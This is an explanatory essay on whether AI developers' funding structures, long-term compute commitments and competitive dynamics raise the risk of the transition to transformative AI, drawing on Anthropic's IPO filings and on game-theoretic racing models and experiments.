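# Would today's financial institutions and collective-action structures make the transition to advanced AI risky?

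## What is the worry, and which institutions does it concern?

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, using money from investors, lenders, suppliers and customers. The companies compete with one another, and neither they nor their governments have an established way to agree to slow down. Some people who study AI governance think this combination makes a disaster with advanced AI more likely than the technology alone would.

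The worry concerns two sets of institutions. Financial institutions are the markets, contracts and company forms through which developers raise money and investors earn a return. Collective-action structures are the bodies, laws and agreements through which rival developers, or the states that host them, can commit to act together.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort the dangers of AI by cause: people misuse it, it pursues goals its makers did not intend, or harm builds up as it spreads through society. They treat competitive pressure and failed coordination separately, as amplifiers that make all of these dangers more likely and more severe. The worry about institutions concerns these amplifiers, and it can be sound even if every developer means well. How much they increase the danger is an empirical question.

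### Transformative AI and the transition

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" to explain what the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was preparing for. Here, the term means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and the transition is the period over which that change happens. *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. The bar is very high, and the smartphone would fall far short of it. Before the industrial revolution, most people farmed and living standards hardly rose from one generation to the next. Both of these changed in the countries that industrialised.

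The definition is based on effects, whereas the more familiar term "artificial general intelligence" is defined by abilities, usually the ability to do any intellectual task that a person can. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) draws this contrast and adds that the transition would take far less time than the earlier revolutions did. The speed matters because tax codes, pension funds and treaties change slowly.

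AI has not had effects on that scale yet, but businesses do pay heavily for it, largely for help with programming and office tasks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has almost 12,000 customers that each pay it at least $100,000 a year, up from under 1,000 a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Yet L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, who sees no financial payoff so far for American companies outside the technology sector. Both findings can be right, since firms may buy a tool long before it raises their profits.

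### Who pays a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Anthropic gives the clearest view of how such a company funds itself, because it had to disclose its finances before its shares began trading in November 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has postponed its listing until next year. Not every frontier developer has the same mix of funding as Anthropic, since Google and Meta can draw on advertising profits.

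Private investors supplied the early money. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic had raised a total of $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, co-led one round with five other firms, including Capital Group and Coatue. These investors want to sell their shares later for much more than they paid. They negotiate terms when they buy, and after that their main way to influence the company is to refuse further funding.

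Amazon and Google are strategic investors: they own part of Anthropic and do business with it. Hindustan Times put Amazon's investment at about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion more subject to conditions, and Google's at about $23 billion, with $20 billion more if Anthropic meets performance targets. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) puts the amount Google can tie to revenue targets at $30 billion. On either figure, a large amount of money depends on Anthropic's growth. The two companies hold 14.7% and 13.7% of Anthropic after the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Their shares carry no votes, so what they can demand of Anthropic comes from contracts. Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether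 or not it uses the computing capacity.

Critics call this circular financing, in which a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Chipmakers also take part. Nvidia, Broadcom, Google and four other technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering, according to *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO* in the Russian trade outlet Sostav. Broadcom also finances chip rent through notes worth $42 billion. Rijo found that the 9% interest on these notes compounds instead of falling due in cash. A supplier that lends this way wants orders first and repayment later, and it can usually enforce both by contract.

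Ordinary corporate debt is a smaller concern. The AI commentator thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has a $15 billion credit line from banks led by Morgan Stanley and that its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. Lenders gain nothing from a company's success beyond repayment with interest, so they care mostly about steady cash. If a borrower defaults, they can seize collateral or push it into bankruptcy.

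Private credit is lending by investment funds outside the banks and the public bond market. It reaches Anthropic indirectly, through a company set up to borrow money, buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. Broadcom backs the debt. Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, described one $60 billion package for Anthropic and other companies in which the investment firm Blackstone was leading an $18 billion junior portion. Junior lenders are repaid only after senior lenders, so they charge more interest. The company, its lenders and Broadcom all depend on Anthropic continuing to pay rent.

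Anthropic then sold shares to the public, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share in the largest initial public offering in history. The price opened at $111.50 and fell to about $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Public shareholders want the price to rise and can sell if it does not, but they can demand very little else. Holders of the publicly traded class of shares have 49.9% of the votes on general matters, and the seven founders control the other 50.1% through a company of their own, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company picks most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop and maintain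 advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it had to file before selling shares.

Customers are the remaining source, now a large one. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that they brought in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million. Customers want a capable, reliable product at a low price. Many large customers have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, so they can switch to whichever rival has the better model that month.

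### Why rivals can race to a result that none of them wants

All of these parties have bargained for something from Anthropic, but some of the possible costs would fall on people who have not. Those costs would be externalities, which are costs or benefits of an action that fall on people other than the one who decides on it. Anthropic's own filing, quoted by the L.A. Times, warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". The company also told investors that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If neither the company nor an insurer could pay for the harm, the victims would bear it.

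Benefits can fall on outsiders too. A public good is something people can use without paying for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A published method for keeping AI systems under human control would be a public good, and so would the extra time to prepare if the leading developers all slowed down. A developer that delays a model loses customers and researchers, while most of the benefit goes to others, so each developer has reason to delay too little.

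This is a collective-action problem, in which each party's best individual choice leaves all of them worse off than a choice they could make together. Business Today reports a possible example. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI developers to slow the release of new capabilities, and Anthropic then launched Opus 5.5 after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. The episode proves little by itself, since Anthropic may have judged the model safe. But thezvi reads the filing as a refusal to slow frontier development alone. In this reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but wants the other measures to apply across the industry.

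Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, separates two versions of the problem. Suppose that developers A and B must each either go slowly or race. The payoffs are illustrative, higher is better, and A's comes first. In the prisoner's dilemma they are:

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

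If B goes slowly, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by going slowly. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by going slowly. A therefore gains one point by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. Both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both went slowly. Trust does not help, because A would gain by racing even if it were certain that B would go slowly. The payoffs have to change, and a penalty of 1.5 points on racing would be enough. A lone racer would then get 2.5, less than the 3 from going slowly. If both raced, each would get 0.5, less than the 1 it could get by going slowly instead.

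The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one of them can catch a hare alone:

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, A does best by copying B. Suppose A thinks B will go slowly with probability *p*. Going slowly then gives A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so going slowly is better when *p* is above one half. Trust is therefore enough, without a fine or an enforcer, if each side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to go slowly. In the prisoner's dilemma, going slowly gives 1 + 2*p* and racing gives 2 + 2*p*, so racing is better by one point however much A trusts B.

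Which table fits AI depends largely on what a developer thinks it would win by racing alone. Anthropic's filing, as Mint read it, in effect puts the market at $40 trillion and also describes AI that humans could no longer understand or control. A company that looks mainly at the market is likely to think the first table applies. A company that expects a reckless winner to lose control of its system along with everyone else should think the second applies, though formal models of racing complicate both.

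### The structures for acting together

Industry bodies can write common safety standards and pass warnings between members. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, and that industry consortia, investors, insurers and large purchasers could make safety a condition of doing business. They drew on published literature, interviews and five tabletop exercises. This evidence reasonably supports the view that such steps are feasible, but it is rather weak evidence that companies would take them under pressure.

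Competition law can discourage AI developers from agreeing to delay a model. It exists to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products or raise prices, and a joint delay may look like such an agreement.

A regulator can impose one rule on every company in its territory, so a developer that slows down no longer falls behind domestic rivals. The regulator's effect depends largely on its mandate. The US Securities and Exchange Commission made Anthropic publish its risks before selling shares, but it is not responsible for deciding whether the company should build the systems in question. Treaties can cover several countries, but each state must then control its own companies and satisfy the others that it has done so. Voluntary accords are quicker to sign, but usually nobody can enforce them. An accord might be enough in a stag hunt if the parties believe each other, but in a prisoner's dilemma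 it would fail unless somebody attached a penalty.

### Four routes to danger

Existing institutions could reward speed. Google's further funding for Anthropic depends on targets, customers can leave for a better model, and Anthropic, on thezvi's reading, tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. Existing institutions could also make it expensive to pause, meaning to deliberately stop some part of AI development, such as training more capable models. The amended filing examined in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) lists $895.4 billion in contractual obligations for Anthropic, and a company that pauses still owes whatever it has promised to pay regardless of use.

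A third possibility is that share prices, insurance premiums and court judgments do not reflect the harm that a developer might do to outsiders, in which case it will take more risk than it would if it had to pay for that harm. The last possibility is that the shock of AI breaks the institutions themselves. Anthropic reached its $40 trillion figure by estimating the value of the work that the world's knowledge workers did in 2025. Wages for that work support households, pay mortgages and fund governments. If AI quickly took over most of the work, those arrangements could fail when people most needed them.

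The opposing view is that existing institutions are good enough, because customers, courts and regulators already punish companies whose products do harm, and a well-funded developer can afford to be careful. Amodei argued along these lines on the day of Anthropic's listing. He said the new money strengthened the company's resolve, and that it would take as long as safety required, whatever the business pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

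## Does competition make AI companies move faster than they would choose together?

In most formal models of AI racing, competing developers move faster than they would if they decided jointly. The previous section's tables used assumed payoffs, but these models derive them from the chance of a disaster, the reward for being first and the number of rivals. The models differ on how easily rivals could stop, and none of them measures the effect of competition in the actual industry.

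### Winning by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the first formal model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

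Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a little safety raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/*µ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se* to it. But its AI also becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which with *n* teams happens one time in *n*. The two effects balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). This is the model's equilibrium, where no team gains by changing only its own choice. The probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

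With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity, *e*, lowers the five-team risk to 60%. All of the risk in this model comes from competition. If the teams decided together, they would all choose total safety, because equal precautions would not change their ranking.

Surprisingly, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead. Adding more teams also generally raises the risk, but it lowers the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability.

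Armstrong and colleagues use a simplified model in which each team chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do. It also has no calendar time, so delay in the model cannot give safety research a chance to catch up.

### A shared hazard and a commercial prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes time and money in its model of the problem. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing capacity among research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, and each developer chooses a share *x* for research on stronger models, which it keeps for the whole period.

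A larger research share shortens the takeoff only modestly. Cutting the share from 50% to 25% delays the finish from 18 months to 22.1 months. The delay is small because computing capacity doubles every six months whatever the developer decides, so a slower developer has more capacity for its later research.

The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI. Part of it comes from using a model of a given capability, and part from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both parts. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower developer spends more months exposed to danger but has more safety knowledge when it reaches the most dangerous stages.

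Gan calls the net benefit of one more month of delay the value of a month, *V*. If *V* is 1%, an extra month lowers cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards over the takeoff, by 0.01. A cumulative hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*^(−*H*), where *e* is now the mathematical constant. For example, a cumulative hazard of 1.39 gives a 75% probability of catastrophe.

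A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, each of the *N* developers keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize against a given rival by *e*^*κ*, where *κ* measures how decisive speed is, so finishing first helps but does not guarantee the prize. At the baseline *κ* of 0.075, a developer one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with one third if all three are level.

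Now suppose that one developer speeds up enough to finish a month sooner. It gains *r*, the monthly discount rate, because it receives its payoff earlier. It also gains *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* from better odds of the prize, where *π* = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of the industry's total final value. The cost is an increase of *V*/*N* in the industry's hazard, since each developer's work accounts for one *N*th of it. The developer keeps speeding up until the cost equals the gain. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

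*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

The right-hand side is the developer's hurdle, the reduction in hazard it requires before accepting another month of delay. If a common rule set the same research share for every developer, none could gain a lead. The industry would also take all of the hazard into account, so its hurdle would be just *r*.

With three developers, *r* at 0.25% a month, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, *Nr* comes to 0.75% and the prize adds 7.5%. A racing developer's hurdle is therefore about 8.3% a month, or 33 times the 0.25% under a common rule. Gan's main results are these:

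| | Compute used for research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

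A research share of 0.06% is close to a complete stop. The common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff and gives no weight to anyone else's losses, so on Gan's assumptions even a selfish industry would slow down this much. But Gan also assumes that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months while developers use almost none of it for research, and investors might not pay for that. The row with a 12-month limit may be closer to what an industry could afford, and there the risk falls only to 47%.

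Two forces make developers move faster when racing than under the common rule. Each developer ignores most of the hazard it adds, and each hopes to take the prize from its rivals. Removing the reward for speed first, while developers still ignore most of their hazard, closes 91% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and the common rule. If developers already count all the hazard from their own research, removing the reward closes only the remaining 39%. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of its hazard behaves as if every benefit of speed were three times as large.

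If one developer alone adopts the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35% and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This is only 27% of the gain from binding all three.

More safety work reduces the risk, but developers use part of the benefit to go faster. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, racing developers increase their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. Gan also calculates what happens if safety research becomes 25% more productive. The risk would fall from 75% to 63% if nobody changed speed, but developers race faster and it falls only to 66%. At the higher productivity levels Gan tried, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the improvement. Gan therefore expects audits like those in the White House Accord of September 2026 to reduce the risk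 without slowing the race.

In the model, open publication is the only other thing that slows developers to the pace set by the common rule. If every developer published all its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk of its own contribution. Real developers fall well short of this because they publish late and keep some findings to themselves. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings.

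### Which of these numbers are results?

The racing figures in the first row are inputs. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan added the assumption that racing developers devote half of their compute to research, then fitted *κ*, the strength of the contest, so that the model would reproduce this speed. At 50% research, the value of a month is 8.3%. Discounting and shared hazard account for 0.75%, and the prize must account for the rest. Nobody has measured how much a month's lead is worth to an AI company.

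The model calculates how a joint decision would differ, given that starting point. When Gan lowers the full-speed probability of catastrophe to 25% and refits the model, the common rule reduces that probability to 3.8%. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's. The gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the prize explains an average of 44% of the gap, down from 65%.

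Many researchers would regard even a 25% risk as high. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5% to 10%, although these are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff. Below a risk of about 11.8%, no value of *κ* makes developers choose 50% research. At a 10% risk, the value of a month at that speed is 0.63%, which is less than the 0.75% hurdle from discounting and shared hazard alone, so developers would go faster than 50% even with no prize to win. A common rule would still be slower, because 0.63% exceeds its hurdle of 0.25%. At low risk, then, competing developers still go too fast for their joint interest, even without a contest for leadership.

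The length of the takeoff matters less for the direction of the result. When Gan varied it from 9 to 36 months while holding *κ* fixed, the risk was 66% to 79% under racing and 4% to 10% under the common rule. If Gan instead requires a 50% research share, the model breaks down for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, because a developer would do better by either slowing almost to zero or going as fast as possible.

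A more important assumption is that delay makes AI safer. If developers learned nothing from safety research, a slower takeoff would only add months of exposure. Each extra month would then have negative value, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan set the rate of learning so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The 40% is another judgment from the same worked example, and the 6% depends on it, so anyone who doubts that a year of safety work would achieve that much has reason to doubt the 6% too.

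Gan's discount rate, *r*, is 0.25% a month, or 3% a year, but investors in risky companies usually want far higher returns. At 15% a year, *r* would be 1.25% a month, and the common rule's hurdle would be five times as high. Even a perfectly coordinated industry would then move faster than in the table, because investors' impatience can speed up development without any rivalry.

### When rivals can respond to each other

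In Gan's model, developers choose a speed once and keep to it. A voluntary promise to go slowly therefore cannot hold, because each developer would gain by breaking it and the others could not respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment and see what the other has done.

A safety threshold represents the state of safety research or institutions' preparedness. It advances at a constant speed *g*, which is between 0 and the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability is above the threshold. Once either firm passes it, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the danger stays the same or rises as the leading firm gets further ahead. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. "Pacing" means that the firms advance together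 at exactly the threshold's speed.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster at which racing would be worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and a permanent race is not, because even a firm whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while. Between these two values, both are equilibria.

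In the paper's example, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. If the firms start level, pacing forever is worth 0.40 to each per unit of current profit and racing is worth about 0.34, so both would rather pace. But a firm that has a small lead and expects its rival to race regardless will race too, because it gets 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up. This is essentially the stag hunt from the previous section, in which the firms' expectations of each other decide the result.

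In the low-hazard range, both firms earn more from racing than from pacing, so their managers could decide together and still choose to race. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster. If a disaster would also harm millions of other people, the firms could be going much too fast for the public even with no coordination problem. An agreement between them would not help, and something would have to make them pay for the harm.

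Under some conditions on the hazard, Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing can last exactly when both firms prefer it to racing. Each firm keeps to the safe speed because it knows the other will race forever if it doesn't. This result is more hopeful than Gan's, but it requires each firm to notice quickly when the other speeds up. In a variant of the model, firms develop new systems internally and reveal them only after a fixed lag. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough, because a longer lag lets a firm that speeds up build a bigger lead before its rival can react. At high risk, pacing survives however long the lag is.

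So openness about capabilities helps here but hurts in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The two results are compatible because teams that make one irrevocable choice can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up, while firms that interact repeatedly can also use it to detect cheating. Frontier developers release models every few months, which is closer to repeated interaction, though a single decisive breakthrough would be closer to a one-time choice.

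Safety research also has different effects in the two recent models, though neither implies that it is pointless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms that stay at the threshold give up less growth. The racing equilibrium remains, however, even when the threshold advances almost as fast as the firms can. In Gan's model, faster safety progress makes each unit of speed less dangerous, so developers choose to move faster.

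In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) used a different argument to reach a conclusion close to Gan's. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which makes its arrival less dangerous. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the risk of doom once one of them succeeds is higher.

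Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Below that size, a firm expects to gain from achieving it. Anthropic's estimate of a $40 trillion market shows why such a threshold could matter, but nobody knows where it lies. Giving each firm more resources always makes the expected arrival earlier, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. The researchers conclude that consolidation, limits on resources, ways for firms to make commitments and a cautious public competitor can each improve welfare in some circumstances.

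In most of this work, fewer rivals means less danger, but the result is not completely general. In Gan's baseline, adding a developer leaves the industry's hazard at any given speed unchanged, so each developer accounts for a smaller part of it. If each new developer instead adds its own fixed hazard, research shares can fall as the number of developers grows, but total risk still rises from one developer to five in Gan's calculations.

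### What people did in an experimental race

All of these models assume that companies calculate well and care only about their payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology.

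In each round, a participant chose either Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The company in front won 100 units, or 50 in a tie. A winner could then lose all its earnings in a setback. The probability of a setback grew with the fraction of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

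A pair that always chose Safe would share the prize at no risk. In the 90% group, a pair that always chose Unsafe would also share it, but each member would then have a 90% chance of losing everything. Participants still chose Unsafe often in all three groups.

Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. They expected less Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the difference was practically zero (−0.027 standard deviations). Participants' general taste for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group after the first data surprised them. Its members played Unsafe more often than the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation.

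The findings on competition come from exploratory analysis, which is more likely to turn up patterns by chance. The clearest finding is that people imitated their opponents. Among people who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead was associated with 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe (p = 0.048), in a regression that adjusts for the player's first move. Without that adjustment, the odds were 21% lower and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with leaders a little more likely to choose it again. The results suggest that people copied a reckless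 opponent, and that being behind may have made some of them less careful.

The experiment also had no control group that played without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Only the player who took the risk could suffer the setback, whereas in the models above a catastrophe hits everyone. Companies also have boards, lawyers and months to think, which the participants lacked.

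### When customers pay for safety

Competition can also push companies to be more careful. An AI product that insults customers or gives them bad legal advice costs its owner money, and a rival with a better product can take its sales. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one provider rents a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots.

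The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safe, then bargains with each firm separately over a fee. The firms then decide how much safety training to add with their own data, and compete for customers. More training data means fewer accidents. Accidents cost the firms money through lost reputation or penalties, but the provider bears none of these costs directly.

Competition generally has the useful effect of making firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so much of its gain is only a transfer within the industry. Suppose there are three firms whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical. A rough calculation from Tsoy's formulas then makes each firm's profit about 1.67 times as sensitive to its accident costs as the industry's profit is.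 If doubling the training data halves the accident rate, the firms end up with about 29% more safety data than the industry as a whole would choose, provided they do some of the training themselves.

Even in Tsoy's model, this effect has limits, because tougher competition also reduces profits. A firm then has less reason to invest in anything, and in some cases total spending on safety falls. The provider has even weaker incentives, because its safety work benefits every firm that uses its AI model but it recovers only part of that benefit through fees. When the provider invests too little, the firms would together be willing to pay it to do more, but they don't because each bargains alone. A legal minimum for safety raises investment in the model, although a very strict one could deter firms from adopting AI or drive the provider out of the market.

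A frontier developer is in the provider's position, so the party with too little reason to make the underlying AI model safe is the one that builds it. Tsoy's main model has only one provider, which rules out a race between developers, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. It covers frequent, fairly small accidents that a firm can reduce by collecting more data. For example, a travel agency whose chatbot misleads people loses bookings to an agency whose chatbot does not. In Gan's model, a catastrophe destroys the careful developers' business along with the careless one's, leaving no customers to switch to the careful developers.

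## Do long-term spending commitments make it too expensive for a developer to stop?

Anthropic could probably afford to stop training new models for a year, but it could not survive much more than two years without sales. The main reason is its long-term contracts for computing power, since it must keep making most of the payments whatever it does with the chips. The racing models in the previous section omit these payments.

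### How a compute commitment works

A compute commitment is a long-term contract to pay for chips or cloud capacity, often whether or not the customer uses them. According to Mint's *Explained*, Anthropic must pay Amazon the difference if it spends less than its $110 billion minimum.

Some contracts are easier to leave than others. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the terms in the October 2026 filing, and these are the largest deals with stated terms:

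| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five years per lease | Only on default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | If Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
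| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After a similar breach, or for capacity that never arrives |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | After a similar breach, or missed delivery or availability targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | After a similar breach or missed delivery; most of the deal also lapses if Lambda cannot lease its site in time |

Payments usually start when the capacity arrives, which can be long after the contract is signed. Anthropic's fees to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rise to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. More Broadcom chips arrive from 2027. Before delivery, much of the total is an off-balance-sheet obligation, meaning a lease, guarantee or purchase contract that a company must pay later but does not yet record as debt. Managers who want to pause training in 2028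 will therefore face bills that the company agreed to in 2026, when a pause may have seemed much less urgent.

Chips also lose value over the life of a contract, since newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Broadcom bears some of this risk in a $63 billion deal from October 2026, in which three banks and Blackstone finance Broadcom equipment for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom must cover the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

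Suppose $40 billion is outstanding and the equipment sells for $20 billion. Broadcom would pay $9 billion to bring the lenders' total to $29 billion, which is 72.5% of the debt, and they would still be $11 billion short. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA thinks Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them.

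The debt can also outlast the chips. If Anthropic deferred $10 billion of rent for five years by paying Broadcom in notes at 9% compound interest, it would end up owing about $15.4 billion, and the chips would be five years old. The rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, and at that rate it would owe $18.4 billion. The notes could then convert into shares at 85% of the market price, leaving other shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

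### How much Anthropic owes, and when

Reported totals for Anthropic's spending commitments have risen from $518 billion to $900.9 billion since September 2026, partly because the figures measure different things. The $518 billion figure comes from a confidential draft prospectus described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. It covers six partners, and about 80% of the spending either cannot be canceled or must be paid regardless of use.

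Anthropic published its filing on October 26 with a warning that the information "is not complete and may be changed". It left the total for its contracts blank, so journalists added them up and reached between $750 billion and $807 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), the highest of these sums combines fixed payments with spending that may never happen. Since the draft, the ceiling on the SpaceXAI deal had risen from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion, and the minimum on the Microsoft contract from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion.

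In November, Anthropic put its own compute commitments at $895.4 billion, then raised the total to $900.9 billion in an amendment on November 10. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The payments average about $5.9 billion a month in the first year, $9.8 billion a month from then until the end of 2030, and $2.5 billion a month afterwards.

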